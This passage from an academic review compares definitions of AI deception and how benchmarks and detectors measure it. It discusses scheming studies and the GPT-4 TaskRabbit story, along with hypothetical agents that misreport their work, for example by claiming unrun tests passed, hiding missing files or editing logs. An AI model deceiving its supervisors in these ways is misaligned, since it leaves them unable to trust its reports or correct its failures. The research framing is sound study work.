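| Strategic | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Logical | No? | No | Partly? | Partly | No | No | No? |
| Signalling | No | Partly? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly? | Partly |
| Listener-loss | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly? | No | Yes? |
| Causal | Partly? | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes? | Partly |

The reasons for the disputed scores are as follows:

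- **Theological, purpose:** Aquinas separates the will to say something false from the will to deceive, but neither comes in degrees.
- **Theological, acts and silence:** Jewish law earns the "yes", and the Christian definitions of lying would not.
- **Theological, baseline:** Rava's question of whether the hearer deceived himself is a start, but his rule is too lenient.
- **Logical, belief:** The definition of belief is exact, but somebody has to supply the agent's beliefs.
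- **Logical, target:** Sarkadi objects that the logics leave out degrees of trust and bias, although they do distinguish credulous hearers from sceptical ones.
- **Logical, measurable:** Detectors of knowing falsehoods use the belief condition, but nobody can yet read the intention condition from a network.
- **Signalling, purpose:** A definition based on function can separate a habit that exists because it misleads from an accident, but not from a plan.
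- **Signalling, adapting target:** Skyrms's account fails here, but later ones partly repair it.
- **Listener-loss, baseline:** The listener's earlier beliefs are a baseline, but a poor substitute for an honest report.
- **Listener-loss, measurable:** Researchers have taken such measurements, but partly with a language model in place of the listener.
- **Causal, belief:** The test works only for beliefs that affect what the agent does.
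- **Causal, adapting target:** A supervisor who knows the agent's habits and ships anyway can still count as deceived, but some people would say that she took a gamble.

No account gets a "yes" for belief, purpose or baseline. Purpose may be the easiest to fix, because Dung's dimensions and the spectrum used by Shi and colleagues could be added to several accounts. Belief needs better experiments. For the baseline, someone has to decide what a supervisor is entitled to expect of the agent, which depends on the job she gave it and can't be determined by measuring the network.

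Engineers also cannot combine the accounts without a rule for choosing between them when they conflict. The listener-loss account counts honest errors as deception but not helpful falsehoods, while the causal account usually does the reverse.

### The case for one theory

Sarkadi proposes bringing the disciplines together in DAMAS, a framework for simulating groups of people and programs that may deceive one another. The main argument for DAMAS is that deception comes from several parts working together, so researchers miss it when they study one part at a time. Logics describe lies precisely but leave out trust. Models of strategy find the best move but rest on assumptions about what each agent knows. Experiments with robots reveal human biases, but the robots can barely reason.

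DAMAS would work at two levels. Detailed simulations would track what each agent believes, and what it thinks the others believe, during a conversation. Broader simulations would leave out most of that detail and track whole populations, for instance to see whether deceivers prosper when lying has few drawbacks. Researchers could add a new model without rewriting the old ones. Analysts would use the simulations to compare several stories about a real event, checking each part of each story against the evidence.

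This would suit the three-agent case. An analyst could rerun the events with one agent mentioning the failures and see whether the supervisor still ships. They could also compare two explanations, one in which the agents coordinated and one in which each summarised its own work. Definitions written for one deceiver and one target don't offer an obvious way to do either.

A framework that can accommodate every model doesn't show which model is right. One module could classify the agent that never ran its tests as a deceiver while another did not, and both would work. Sarkadi does adopt a general definition, in which the deceiver intends to make the target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve a further goal. But this definition excludes reflex mimicry, so adopting it takes a side in the dispute without resolving it.

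More recent work from the same circle is narrower. Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Deception*, asked specialists in fields from cybersecurity to marketing to examine 21 factors that help people deceive others. They report on two of these: repeating a falsehood through several channels, and applying pressure through trust, ego, urgency or the example of others. They want to build a program that is as fallible as a human observer but can warn that someone may be deceiving it. Such a program would supply a model of the target, one of the seven requirements.

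Summerfield and colleagues argue for theory on different grounds, by showing what happens without one. Some studies of scheming count harmful behaviour that the researchers asked for. Others count it only if the model worked out an indirectly stated goal, and others only if nobody prompted or rewarded it. Because all of them report "scheming", readers may think the findings support one another. In a well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf, and that outsiders can't see what hints were in the prompts.

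This is a good argument for saying exactly what each study tests, but it doesn't require every study to test the same thing. A shared definition also wouldn't have supplied the missing prompts.

### The case for several definitions

People who favour several working definitions argue that different jobs require different evidence. The auditors in *ASSERT*, for example, have only a transcript, so they leave intent out of their definition. *AgentDecept* has records of what each agent did, so it can be more exact. It excludes open refusals, admitted uncertainty, work that the agent admits is incomplete, and cases where the agent trusted a corrupted tool it had no reason to suspect. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) measures benefit by whether a falsehood helps the model follow its instructions, assuming that the recipient is rational but credulous. Using the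 same assumed recipient for every model makes the models easier to compare.

The remedies differ too. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement is proven to treat anxiety. The model may lack good information, it may have learned to agree with users, or it may have the goal of keeping this user engaged. Better training signals should help in the first two cases, while the third calls for limits on the model's objectives. A company that only wants to count misleading claims can ignore the difference. Shkolnikov similarly argues that Park's broad definition suits classifying risks but is too coarse for finding mechanisms.

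If every team is free to choose its own definition of deception, they may all choose the one that is easiest to measure, and nobody may test the hard cases. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for made-up claims. Only 18% test for omissions, and three touch on misleading truths, none as its main subject. They suggest that omission tests are scarce because the designer has to specify what the model should have said. Yet Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, argue from a study of legislation that models can mislead by phrasing alone.

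Separate definitions also make results hard to compare. Suppose an agent imports eight of ten files and reports that it imported all ten. *AgentDecept* labels this only as a false statement, while the scheme it adapts also allows a label for concealing the two missing files. Two teams using these two schemes could agree about every fact in a set of transcripts and still publish different rates of concealment.

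Teams could reduce both problems without agreeing on a theory. Each could publish how its definition labels the same ten cases, including any the definition isn't meant to cover. Readers would then see when two teams were measuring different things, for example if one team's "deception" includes honest errors and another's excludes omissions. The comparison wouldn't settle which team was right.

### Tools first, or a different concept?

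Some researchers worry that the search for a perfect definition will delay the use of tools that already help. People made useful thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was. Similarly, engineers can sometimes detect that a model's output contradicts what it represents as true, and they can use this method without first explaining every kind of intention.

The best reply is that thermometer makers could check their instruments against fixed points, such as melting ice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they could use in this way. This is a reason to interpret a detector's score cautiously, but not to stop using the detector. Plain lies and honest errors about test results can serve as fixed points for a tool that checks test reports, because engineers can compare the reports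 with a log, but these examples can't show that the tool would also catch a model that schemes patiently.

Others would replace the concept. According to the survey *AI Deception*, cognitive scientists connect deception with modelling other minds, while researchers in formal verification often treat it as misalignment that an observer can only partly see. A word used in such different ways may confuse more than it helps. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, proposes "epistemic betrayal" instead. This occurs when a system chooses misleading outputs even though more transparent ones are available and someone depends on the system for information. Ryder ranks cases by how badly they damage people's means of correcting the error, without referring to mental states.

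This ranking would be useful to a supervisor, who can still discover the failures if an agent writes a false summary but leaves the log alone, but may never find them if the agent also edits the log. Ryder's definition also includes something like a baseline, because it takes into account what else the system could have said and whether the listener depended on it. But it is hard to say what "choosing" means without bringing back purpose. An agent that misread its log could also have attached the log, so the definition needs some way to excuse that agent. "Betrayal" also sounds at least as accusatory as "deception".

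Narrower concepts such as the knowing falsehood avoid some of these problems, and engineers should use them where they fit. But each one leaves something out, and people need the broader concept of deception to notice what is missing. For example, a company that counts only knowing falsehoods needs another measure to catch statements that are true but misleading.
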